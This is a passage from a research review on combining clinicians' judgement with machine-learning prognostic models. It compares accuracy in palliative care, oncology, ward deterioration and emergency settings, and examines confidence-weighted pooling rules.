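| Clinicians, same patients as PiPS-A | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| PiPS-B | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| Agreed forecast, same patients as PiPS-B | 53.7% | 61.6% |

PiPS-B beat doctors and nurses working alone in the first study, but it did not significantly beat the agreed forecast in either study. It was as accurate in the second study as in the first, although models often do worse on new patients. Its lead disappeared because the clinicians did much better in the second study.

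Neither study reported a combination of the model and the agreed forecast, but the PiPS2 counts show how much room there was for improvement. Of 1,484 patients, PiPS-B and the clinicians were both right for 685 and both wrong for 345. Only the model was right for 225, and only the clinicians for 229. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right for 77% of patients, compared with about 61% for either alone.

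No real rule would reach 77%, and a rule that always favoured one side in a disagreement would gain nothing. But the conditions for pooling look good, because the model and the clinicians were equally accurate and the correlation between one being right and the other being right was only about 0.35. Averaging their survival probabilities would be a much better test than comparing categories, and PiPS2 collected suitable data. The models give probabilities of surviving 14 and 56 days, and the doctors gave theirs for 15 and 60.

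### Oncologists and machine learning

*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) compared 74 oncology clinicians with a model at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California. Whenever clinicians ordered a new treatment for metastatic cancer, software prompted them to say whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. The model used 493 features from the patient's record, and the clinicians did not see its forecasts. Across 3,099 pairs of forecasts for 2,041 patients, the clinicians' AUROC was 0.60 and the model's was 0.81.

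That gap exaggerates the model's advantage, because the clinicians could answer only yes or no while the model gave a score. Zachariah and colleagues also converted the model's score to a yes or no, using the cut-off at which it identified the same share of deaths as the clinicians did, 30%. The model's AUROC with those yes-or-no answers works out at only 0.63. The model was still clearly better at that cut-off, since 60% of the patients it flagged died within three months, compared with 35% of those the clinicians flagged.

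These clinicians missed far more deaths than usual. The surprise question identified 69% of deaths across studies of 68,829 patients with various illnesses, pooled in Gupta, Burgess and colleagues' *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (2024). The timing of the question may partly explain the missed deaths, because a doctor who has just ordered a new treatment may not want to record that the patient could well die within three months.

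Zachariah and colleagues tested only one combination, an "and" rule that flagged a patient only when both the clinician and the model did. Its flags were correct 69% of the time, but it identified only 12.5% of deaths. A stricter cut-off for the model alone would also have made its flags more reliable, so this result does not show that adding the clinicians' predictions helped.

We estimate from the published figures that an "or" rule would have identified about 46% of deaths, and that about 40% of its flags would have been right. Among patients with gastrointestinal cancer, the model alone identified 53% of deaths, and 44% of its flags were right. Those patients had almost the same death rate as the whole group, and the model ranked them about as well as it ranked the whole group. Adding the clinicians' answers in this way would therefore probably have made the model's flags worse.

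The difference between model and physicians was smaller in a Stanford study. In *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time*, Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the records of 14,600 patients with metastatic cancer, including the text of doctors' notes. They compared its predictions with radiation oncologists' forecasts for 685 other patients. For survival to one year, the AUROC was 0.77 for the model and 0.72 for the physicians (confidence interval 0.63 to 0.81). A simpler model that used only the patient's ability to function had an AUROC of 0.68.

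Gensheimer and colleagues did not report a combination, but we can estimate how well one might have performed. If the two sets of forecasts have normal distributions and a correlation of 0.5 among patients with the same outcome, combining them with the best weights would give an AUROC of 0.78. A correlation of 0.3 would give 0.80. The estimate of 0.78 may be more realistic, because forecasts from a model that uses doctors' notes probably already reflect some of the doctors' opinions.

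One study tested more directly whether clinicians' judgment adds information to a model's prediction. Kao, Zucker and colleagues (2022), in *Improving survival prognostication in patients with metastatic cancer through clinical judgment*, asked a nurse and a physician whether each of 73 patients would live longer or shorter than a four-item model predicted. The nurses were right 62% of the time and the physicians 60%, and neither group was significantly more accurate when confident. This is weak evidence that clinicians add information, because with 73 patients guessing could easily produce a result of 60%, and if the model's estimates were too short, a clinician could also do well by always answering "longer".

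The best evidence for combining the two prognoses comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death* (2024) covers 911 patients admitted there, a quarter of whom died within 45 days. Researchers emailed each patient's clinicians on the first afternoon and asked for the risk of death as a percentage. Their regression model used routine blood tests, age, sex, body measurements and recent admissions. The AUROC was 0.753 for the clinicians, 0.834 for the model and 0.853 for the combination.

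The improvement over the model was statistically significant but small, about the same size as in SNAP-2. Overfitting could explain little of it, because there were 229 deaths and only two forecasts to weigh. The clinicians also had relevant information that the model lacked, such as the stage of the cancer and how well the patient could function.

Better clinician forecasts might have increased the gain. Clinicians who had known the patient for at least a week had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for those who had not. When two clinicians gave forecasts for the same patient, they differed by more than 20 percentage points 43% of the time. The study used one of the two at random, but averaging them would probably have reduced the noise. But clinicians answered only 31% of the emails, and a rule used for every patient would also need the missing forecasts.

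Researchers are still publishing many models, and *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, describes predicting death and survival as the most studied use of machine learning in the field. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a combination of oncologists' forecasts and a model's. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, compared an academic model with a commercial one but did not include clinicians' forecasts.

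Two other studies from 2025 tested assisted judgement. One used FaceAge, a model that estimates a person's biological age from a photograph of the face. According to The ASCO Post's *AI model estimates biological age and predicts survival in patients with cancer*, FaceAge could raise physicians' AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80 for patients receiving palliative radiotherapy. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers developed FaceAge, reports that the model outperformed clinicians at predicting short-term life expectancy, so the harder test would be whether physicians using it outperform the model alone.

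The other study, *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), gave 51 oncologists written descriptions of three patients. The oncologists' accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when they saw a hypothetical model's forecast. But because the patients were invented, the researchers scored the answers against a prognostic index, on which they had also based the model's forecasts. Whenever the model gave a number of months, an oncologist could get a perfect score by copying it. The study therefore shows how far oncologists followed the model, but it could not have shown them improving on it.

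### Why some combinations failed

| Study | Forecast period | Clinicians' AUROC | Model's AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | 30 days | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | 45 days | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Zachariah and colleagues | 3 months | 0.60 (yes or no) | 0.81 | 0.56 ("and" rule) |
| Gensheimer and colleagues | 1 year | 0.72 | 0.77 | not reported |
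| Owusuaa and colleagues | 1 year | 0.69 (yes or no) | 0.71 (blood tests) | 0.77 |

If the model has an AUROC of 0.78, as in Hui's study, and both forecasts get equal weight, then under the same assumptions as before the clinician's forecast helps only if its AUROC is above 0.63. That minimum rises to 0.68 if the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 among patients with the same outcome. Hui's clinicians, at 0.57, were well below it. For a model as good as Memorial Sloan Kettering's, the minimum would be about 0.72, and the clinicians there were above it.

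This limit does not apply when the weights are fitted, because the regression can give a poor forecaster almost no weight. Hospitals without enough data to fit weights could at least check their clinicians' AUROC before adopting a score like the Palliative Prognostic Score.

The Memorial Sloan Kettering clinicians overestimated the risk of death so much that, for any decision requiring a risk of at least 50%, acting on their forecasts would have been worse than flagging nobody. A regression can correct this bias, but it has to be fitted to local data. Halving the clinicians' survival estimates, as Parkes's remark suggests, would have made these forecasts even worse.

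Correcting the average may not be enough either. At the same model-predicted risk, and after adjustment for other characteristics, the Memorial Sloan Kettering clinicians estimated the risk of death to be 8 percentage points higher for Asian American patients than for white patients, and 6 points higher for African American patients. Their estimates were also 7 points higher for patients who did not speak English than for those who did. The clinicians may have known something about these patients that the model missed, but if the differences were bias, the combined forecast would retain some of it. A hospital should therefore check calibration within each group as well as overall.

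Forecast length matters less than one might expect. Combined forecasts beat both clinicians and models at 45 days and at one year, as SUPPORT's had at 180 days. The clearest failure was at 30 days. Clinicians forecast better over shorter periods, but Stone and Chu's team overstate how much better. On the index they report, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average risk. The published scores for doctors fall from 0.92 at seven days to 0.58 at 60. The index requires dividing the doctors' Brier score by that of the average-risk forecast, but the team appear to have divided it by the survival rate. The corrected scores are about 0.41 at seven days and 0.25 at 60.

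The best weights for clinicians' and models' forecasts may change with the forecast period. At City of Hope, most of the model's advantage came from patients very close to death. When Zachariah and colleagues left out forecasts made in the last five weeks of life, the model's flags were right about as often as the clinicians'. A rule fitted to three-month forecasts might therefore give clinicians too little weight in one-year forecasts.

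Doctors are usually right when they predict that a patient is about to die, but they miss many of the patients who are. In PiPS2, they expected 122 patients to die within a week, and 94 did. They missed 157 of the 251 patients who died in that week. PiPS-B might have identified some of those 157, since it had an AUROC of 0.84 for survival to 14 days.

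## Results from predicting deterioration on wards and in emergency departments

Most patients on an ordinary hospital ward will recover, but staff need to know which patients are about to get suddenly worse. Forecasts usually cover cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, often within the next 24 hours. Many hospitals use an early-warning score to predict these events. Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and newer machine-learning models add blood tests and medical history. A high score or a nurse's concern can prompt a call to a rapid response team, which specialises in treating deteriorating patients.

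### Rare events and repeated alarms

Few patients deteriorate on any given day, so even a good forecaster raises mostly false alarms. In *Patient Acuity Rating*, Edelson, Retzer and colleagues had 40 clinicians rate how unstable their patients were on a seven-point scale. On 74 of 3,419 patient-days, or about 2%, a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care followed within 24 hours. Clinicians gave ratings of 4 or higher before 82% of these events, but also on 32% of the patient-days when no event followed, which works out to about 18 false alarms for every correct one.

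The forecasts are also repeated. Some hospital software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so it could raise a false alarm up to 96 times a day for each patient. A useful combination therefore has to find more of the patients who will deteriorate without adding many alarms. AUROC measures this poorly because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would overwhelm a ward with alarms. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, asked physicians and nurses in Toronto how many false alarms they would tolerate. The clinicians would accept no more than two for each true alarm.

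Pooling is also difficult because a nurse might give a forecast once a shift, while the model's forecast keeps changing. By late afternoon, a pool would combine a current model forecast with a nurse's opinion from the morning.

Better forecasts matter most for patients who already look unwell. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a retrospective study of two million hospital encounters in Denmark, which compared NEWS with a machine-learning model for predicting death within 24 hours. Across all patients, the model made at most 1.9 more correct identifications per 10,000 than NEWS, but among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, it made 78.1 more. If clinicians' judgement adds information in the same way, a hospital might get most of the benefit by asking for that judgement only when the score is high.

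### Nurses' and doctors' judgement alone

The acuity ratings had an AUROC of 0.82 overall, ranging from 0.69 for residents (doctors in training) to 0.85 for attending physicians.

Nurses appear to do even better. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four American wards to record a "worry factor" from 0 to 4 for each patient at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts. The worry factor predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.96 using all five levels and 0.92 when the researchers merged them into three. Independent reviewers confirmed 77% of the possible deteriorations that nurses identified. The figure was 68% for nurses with under a year's experience and 79% for the rest.

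These AUROCs are higher than those of most published early-warning scores, but there are two reasons to discount them. Nurses recorded 405 of their 487 scores of 3 or 4 partway through a shift, when the patient may already have been visibly worse. A nurse who recorded a 4 an hour before the transfer counted as having predicted it. The outcome also depends partly on the nurse. When worry rose to 4 during a shift, nurses called a doctor or other senior clinician 98% of the time, and such a call can lead to a transfer.

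Transfers to intensive care were also rare, at 0.15% of patient-days. At a score of 4, the risk was about 38 times as high, but only 5.8%. That is still valuable information, but a rule that sent every such patient to intensive care would be wrong most of the time.

Some evidence suggests that nurses notice deterioration early. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often described worry before the vital signs changed. However, all of its evidence was retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember having been worried.

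### Adding judgement to a score

To find out whether judgement adds anything to a score, researchers have to test the two together. Three ward studies did so:

| Study | Judgement alone (AUROC) | Score or model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch nurses (DENWIS) | 0.81 (worry), 0.85 (indicators) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Arnold and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 or 0.75 |
| Verma and colleagues | 0.64 (yes or no) | 0.77 | 0.71 ("or" rule) |

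The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) breaks a nurse's worry into its causes. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* lists nine indicators: breathing, circulation, rigors (shivering), mentation, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's own feelings and the nurse's subjective observations. Nurses on three surgical wards in a Dutch hospital scored 3,522 patients once a shift or whenever they were worried. Of these patients, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care.

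The nurses' indicators ranked patients about as well as the early-warning score. Adding general worry to the indicators raised their AUROC from 0.85 to 0.87, and adding the early-warning score brought it to 0.91, which is 0.05 higher than the score alone. But a regression with at least ten inputs and only 102 events can easily overfit, so a simple worry rating would be a safer input for a hospital with little data.

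The Dutch researchers excluded patients who were not to be admitted to intensive care or were no longer receiving curative treatment. This was sensible, because a nurse may correctly expect such a patient to die but see no reason for anyone to raise an alarm.

The closest equivalent study of doctors is *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system* (Arnold, Davis and colleagues, 2019). At the end of the day shift, researchers asked interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) to estimate the percentage chance that each of their patients would deteriorate within 24 hours. They recorded the Rothman Index, a commercial early-warning score, at the same time. The interns could have looked up the score, but informal polling suggested that they did not. There were 35 deteriorations over 1,874 patient-days.

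The combination ranked patients better than the interns (p = 0.016) and slightly better than the index (p = 0.05). Arnold and colleagues give the combination's AUROC as 0.78 in their results and 0.75 in their abstract, so the gain over the index was either 0.05 or 0.02. They had grouped both forecasts into low, medium and high risk, so some of the gain may again come from breaking ties. The interns' original percentages might have had an AUROC above 0.70.

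The published counts show what happened when the interns and the index disagreed:

| Who rated the patient high-risk | Patient-days | Deteriorated within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,478 | 1.0% |
| Interns only | 161 | 3.7% |
| Index only | 174 | 4.0% |
| Both | 61 | 11.5% |

As with the older people with diabetes, the interns and the index were about equally reliable when they disagreed, and the risk was highest when both flagged a patient. An "or" rule, which flags a patient if either does, would have flagged 396 patient-days and found 20 of the 35 deteriorations, compared with 13 for the interns and 14 for the index. But if a hospital had used only the index and reached 396 flags by adding medium-risk patients at random, it would have found about 18. The rule's advantage at the same number of flags is therefore about two deteriorations, which could easily be due to chance.

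Verma and colleagues' results look worse in the table than they are. Their Toronto study collected 3,374 forecasts from attending physicians, residents and nurses during 960 hospital stays. The clinicians said which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care at any time during the stay. The model's forecast was the highest risk it had estimated in the previous 48 hours, because a real alarm would have sounded at that point.

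The model's AUROC of 0.77 was calculated from its full range of predicted risks. When its predictions are reduced to yes-or-no alarms, like those of the "or" rule, its AUROC is about 0.61 based on the published counts, below the rule's 0.71. The "or" rule identified 49% of the patients who died or went to intensive care, compared with about 33% for the clinicians and 25% for the model. A third of the rule's alarms were correct, which just met the limit of two false alarms for each true one.

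Here too, it is fairer to compare the "or" rule with the model alone at a lower threshold. If the model's risks were roughly normally distributed, it would have detected between 32% and 42% of the events at the threshold that gave as many false alarms as the "or" rule. The combination probably beat both the clinicians and the model, though a direct test would be better than this estimate.

The model was also better at predicting transfers to intensive care, while the physicians were better at predicting deaths. Among patients whom only the model flagged, 20% went to intensive care, compared with 8% of those whom only the clinicians flagged, though about 20% of each group died. This may be because clinicians knew which dying patients would not want intensive care. A hospital that wants to predict both events might do better to fit separate weights for each event than to combine the two into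 one outcome.

As with the surgical teams in SNAP-2, successful treatment could have made some of the interns' correct warnings look like false alarms, which Arnold and colleagues acknowledge. Nurses' worry can instead look more accurate than it is, because a call for help may itself cause the transfer that counts as a correct forecast. A regression fitted to these outcomes could give nurses too much weight and doctors too little.

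### Emergency doctors without their patients

Doctors in an emergency department have to judge a patient's risk within a couple of hours of arrival. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021) cites AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for doctors' judgement of the risk of death there.

A study at a Dutch hospital compared a machine-learning model with four physicians, two consultants and two residents. The researchers trained the model on 1,244 patients with sepsis and tested it on 100 others, 13 of whom died within 31 days. The physicians predicted whether each of the 100 would die. The model had an AUROC of 0.85 and the physicians averaged 0.74, about the same as the SOFA score. The model identified 92% of the deaths and the physicians 72%, with similar false-alarm rates.

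The 92% represents 12 of the 13 patients who died. Van Doorn and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 95%, which is much too narrow. An exact calculation gives 64% to nearly 100%. The model's lead over the physicians in AUROC was not consistently significant, with p-values from 0.032 to 0.189. The model also overestimated the risk. It gave about 31 patients more than a 50% chance of dying, and 12 of them died, so a hospital would have to recalibrate it before averaging its forecasts with a doctor's.

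A more basic problem is that the physicians never saw the patients. They read a simulated electronic record that the researchers had assembled afterwards from clinical and laboratory data. They could not see that a patient was grey, frightened or too breathless to finish a sentence, or ask the family how quickly the symptoms came on. Van Doorn and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the physicians as a result.

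This matters even more for combining forecasts than for comparing them. A physician who reads only the recorded data can interpret it differently from the model, but has no additional information to contribute. The model, however, may have benefited from the judgement of doctors who saw the patients, because its inputs included whether anyone had ordered each blood test. The study did not test a combination, and combining these forecasts would have shown little about what bedside doctors can add.

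### A test for information that the algorithm lacks

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to check whether clinicians know something about the outcome that an algorithm's inputs do not contain. It needs only past decisions, outcomes and inputs, and it works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded inputs are the same, or as close as possible. An algorithm must treat two patients with identical inputs alike.
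2. Count the physicians' errors, for example the patients they sent home who turned out to need hospital treatment.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions, so that each gets the one made for the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat this many times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the physicians used only the recorded inputs, swapping the decisions between the two patients in a pair should make no difference, and the real decisions would have about as many errors as a typical shuffle. If almost every shuffle has more errors, the physicians must have been distinguishing between patients who look the same to the algorithm.

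Suppose that in each of ten pairs, the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one needed hospital treatment. Pairs with the same decision or the same outcome don't affect the result, because swapping their decisions changes nothing. If the physicians admitted the right patient in nine of the ten pairs, random swapping would do at least as well only 11 times in 1,024, or about 1% of the time, which would be good evidence that the physicians knew something extra.

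Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at a large academic hospital system. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests, the patient's sex, and certain symptoms and other diseases. The physicians' decisions to admit or discharge appeared to contain information that the score's inputs lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

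In this situation, replacing the less accurate forecaster would waste information. With enough data to fit the weights, a combination could beat both the score and any other algorithm limited to the same inputs. The test does not show how large the gain would be. The gain also depends on the algorithm's inputs, since a model that used the whole medical record might already capture what the physicians knew.

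The patients in each pair also have to be closely matched. If one patient's blood pressure is slightly lower than the other's, the physicians may be responding to a difference that is also in the algorithm's data. Admission can itself affect the outcome, because a patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to receive a blood transfusion than an identical patient at home. That would make the decision to admit look wiser than it was.

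### Better forecasts and better outcomes

A more accurate forecast helps patients only if someone acts on it in time and the action works. Verma and colleagues cite a review of 18 studies of automated deterioration alerts, only four of which reported significant improvements in clinical outcomes.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), a system that applies machine learning to nursing records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often than the routine requires and to write extra comments. The model treats these patterns as signs of risk, and the system shows the result to the whole care team.

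Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, across about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) report that unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter. Those transfers would count as deteriorations in most of the forecasting studies, but here they may have helped to reduce deaths.

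CONCERN depends on nurses' suspicions because its purpose is to alert doctors to worries they might not otherwise hear about. This dependence would be a drawback if the model's forecasts were pooled with the nurses' own. The trial did not test whether nurses could have alerted doctors just as effectively by entering a worry score themselves.

The evidence for automatic alarms is weaker because it comes from observational studies. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model built into their records software. The software notified the rapid response team directly when a patient's risk reached the top band, a score of 60 or more according to Becker's Hospital Review.

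After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The response team saw patients in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for risk and by 18% after it. Some of the improvement therefore came from the later patients being less ill to begin with, and the adjustment may not have removed all of that difference. Other changes in care over the same period could also have contributed.

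*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a stronger observational design to study alerts from the same index on four wards of one hospital. Patients just above the alert threshold should be similar to those just below it, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the response to it. Among 9,938 patients, the study linked the intervention to a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This estimate applies mainly to patients near the threshold.

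Fewer rapid response calls counted as a success on those wards, while the New Jersey system was meant to increase calls. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of whether patients benefited, and deaths are a better one.

The Epic index does not predict deterioration especially well. NEWS, which is free and needs no AI, significantly outperformed it in a comparison of six early-warning scores across 362,926 hospital encounters. If the New Jersey system did save lives, the response to its alerts probably mattered more than the precision of its forecasts. The researchers credit a package that included the alerts, staff training and greater awareness. Sending the team to every patient with a high NEWS, or to every patient whose nurse was worried, might have worked as well.

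## When stated certainty should set the weight

A pooling rule with fixed weights gives a doctor's forecast the same weight whether the doctor has known the patient for years or just met them. Doctors can often say which of their forecasts they trust, so it seems sensible to give those forecasts more weight, as Marcin's study of children in intensive care did with the staff's forecasts. This improves a pool only if doctors are more certain in the cases where they are more accurate than the model, and that condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

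### An extreme forecast and a sure one

"This patient has a 95% chance of dying" and "I am sure of my forecast" are different statements. A doctor who has treated hundreds of similar patients and seen about 40% of them die can be very sure that the next one's risk is 40%. Another doctor might say 40% because they know almost nothing about the patient, then change it to 15% or 80% after reading the notes.

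Pooling rules that use log-odds already give extreme forecasts more influence. A forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41 and a forecast of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, so with the same weight the second moves the pool about seven times as far. But a well-founded forecast of 40% and a guess of 40% have the same effect if they are given the same weight.

Weighting clinicians' estimates by how sure they are could reduce error much more than fixed weights do. In the earlier example, the model's estimate of a patient's risk was typically off by 10 percentage points and the clinician's by 15, and the best fixed weights reduced the typical error only to 9.8. Suppose the clinician is sure half the time, and is off by 8 points when sure and 20 when unsure, which still averages out at about 15. If the model is off by 10 in both cases and the error correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the clinician is 71%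 when sure and zero when unsure, which reduces the typical error to 8.9. For the man with pneumonia, the pooled risk would be 61% if the doctor was sure of the 70% estimate. If not, it would be the model's estimate of 40%.

This requires clinicians to know which of their forecasts are good. Some evidence suggests that they understand how uncertain survival is in general. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), oncologists in Sydney estimated, for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. These ranges were fairly accurate, since 10% of the patients died before the worst-case (90%) time and 17% outlived the best-case (10%) time. Yet only 29% of the middle estimates were within a third of the patient's actual survival.

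An oncologist could produce ranges like these without knowing which forecasts were more reliable. About 4% of the patients lived no longer than a sixth of the middle estimate, and 6% lived at least three to four times as long as estimated. Applying the same multiples to every patient would therefore have given reasonable ranges, which is roughly what Stockler and colleagues recommend. A doctor's certainty can set the weights only if it is higher for patients whose forecasts have smaller errors.

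If the question is whether a patient will die, the two kinds of certainty are the same, because being 80% confident that the patient will die means forecasting an 80% risk of death. Most experiments on confidence ask yes-or-no questions like this.

### Following the more confident forecaster

The simplest way to use certainty is to accept the answer of whoever is more confident. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this on people who never spoke to each other. Each of 38 volunteers judged which of two brief displays contained an odd shape and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired volunteers of similar accuracy and, for each judgment, took the more confident one's answer. This rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with an average of 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and it beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Taking the answer of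 the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

The rule backfired on questions that most people got wrong. When volunteers compared lines and shapes that Koriat had chosen to mislead them, the better member was right 26.6% of the time, the more confident one 19.9%, and the less confident one 31.9%. Koriat proposes that confidence depends on how consistently the considerations that come to mind favour one answer. People tend to think of the same considerations, so their confidence follows the popular answer, which is usually correct. But if two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

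Some patients can mislead doctors in the way the Sydney example misleads people. A patient with a dangerous illness may look just like the many patients who have a mild one, and most doctors would then be confidently wrong. A model trained on the same symptoms and test results might be too. Koriat's rule would help with typical patients but do harm with the misleading ones, and nobody can tell them apart at the bedside.

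A clinician and a model also differ from Koriat's pairs, whose members were about equally accurate and used the same confidence scale. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) applied the rule to 29 unmatched pairs. The rule beat the stronger member only when the weaker member's sensitivity, a measure of how well they could see the difference, was more than about 60% of the stronger member's. Below that, the pair would have done better to ignore the weaker member.

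Koriat had adjusted everyone's ratings to have the same average and spread, so that people who always sound confident would not win every disagreement. Bang and colleagues found that this adjustment helped well-matched pairs but slightly harmed mismatched ones, probably because the better member had good reason to be more confident. A hospital would face the same problem when comparing a doctor's "very sure" with a model's 0.85. It can solve this by looking up how often each has been right when expressing that much confidence.

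### A Bayesian combination

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built this into a statistical model. They asked 145 people to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category.

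The method assumes that the person and the network each have a hidden score for each category, and that the correct category tends to score higher. It uses photographs with known answers to estimate how well each one's scores identify the correct category, how closely the two sets of scores correlate, and what hidden score a person's confidence rating of "high" usually reflects. For a new photograph, it finds the most probable category given the person's answer and confidence and the network's probabilities. A confident answer counts for more only to the extent that confident answers were right more often on the photographs with known answers.

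The table gives the combination's accuracy with and without each kind of confidence.

| Confidence used | Least blurred photographs | Most blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person's and network's | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Network's only | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Person's only | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Neither | 90.1% | 67.4% |

The person's confidence added a percentage point or less once the method had the network's probabilities. The network's confidence added more, but the network gave probabilities for all 16 categories, while people rated their confidence only in the one they chose. A forecast of death or survival has only two categories, so a model would lose that advantage.

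The photograph results are also relevant to whether a second doctor could replace the model. Two people's hidden scores correlated at about 0.7, compared with 0.4 for a person and a network. Adding a network to one person could therefore help more than adding a second person, even if the network was somewhat less accurate than people, but only when their accuracy was close.

Confidence may not have helped even with the photographs. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed some of them with a simpler and much faster method, logistic regression. Their combinations of a person and a network did just as well when confidence was left out. The networks gave nearly all their answers a high probability, so those probabilities were little help in identifying the wrong ones.

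Confidence did matter in their second task, in which neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to tell a study's real results from altered ones. Adding a person to one or more language models always improved accuracy when the regression used confidence, but not reliably without it. In this task, both the people and the language models were right more often when they were more confident.

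### Certainty and easy cases

Suppose a clinician is sure about half of their patients and unsure about the other half. The clinician's prognoses are right for 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 70% overall, while a model's are right for 72% of each group. Following the clinician when they are sure and the model otherwise gives the right prognosis for 76% of patients, which is better than either alone.

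The next table compares this with two other cases. The clinician is still right 70% of the time overall and the model 72%.

| What the clinician's certainty shows | Clinician right when sure / unsure | Model right on the same patients | Following the clinician when sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the clinician beats the model | 80% / 60% | 72% / 72% | 76% |
| Nothing | 70% / 70% | 72% / 72% | 71% |
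| Which patients are easy | 80% / 60% | 82% / 62% | 71% |

In the bottom row the clinician's self-knowledge is as good as in the top row, but it is useless for choosing between the forecasts. The patients the clinician is sure about are easy for the model too, and the model is two points better in both groups. The change in accuracy compared with using the model alone is

share of patients the clinician is sure about × (clinician's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

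That is 0.5 × (80 − 72), or 4 points, in the top row and 0.5 × (80 − 82), or −1 point, in the bottom row. Donahue and colleagues' condition for beating both forecasters also requires giving the human more weight where the algorithm does badly *relative to the human*.

Nearly all the clinical evidence comes from studies that report only how often clinicians were right when confident, which is not enough to distinguish the top row from the bottom one.

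### How well clinicians' certainty tracks their accuracy

Clinicians are often no more accurate when they are more confident. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) asked eight experienced oncologists in South Korea how many weeks each of 200 patients would live, and how confident they were from 0 to 100%. A forecast counted as accurate if it was within a third of the actual survival time. The oncologists were accurate for 35.1% of patients when their confidence was 40–60%, and for 31.4% when it was 70–100%. Confidence and accuracy were not significantly associated (P = 0.359).

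The percentages imply 114 less confident forecasts and 86 more confident ones. With so few, the more confident forecasts could truly be anywhere from about 17 percentage points less accurate than the others to about 10 points more accurate. The test was also hard. A doctor who knew every patient's median survival exactly would pass only about a quarter of the time if each patient's survival followed the exponential curve that Stockler and colleagues found for their patients as a group. Most results in such a test depend on luck, which an oncologist's confidence cannot predict.

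Confidence ratings may also have varied more between oncologists than between each oncologist's patients. If a modest oncologist says 50% about everyone and a bold one says 90%, the difference reflects their personalities. Kim and colleagues suggest that modesty may have affected the results.

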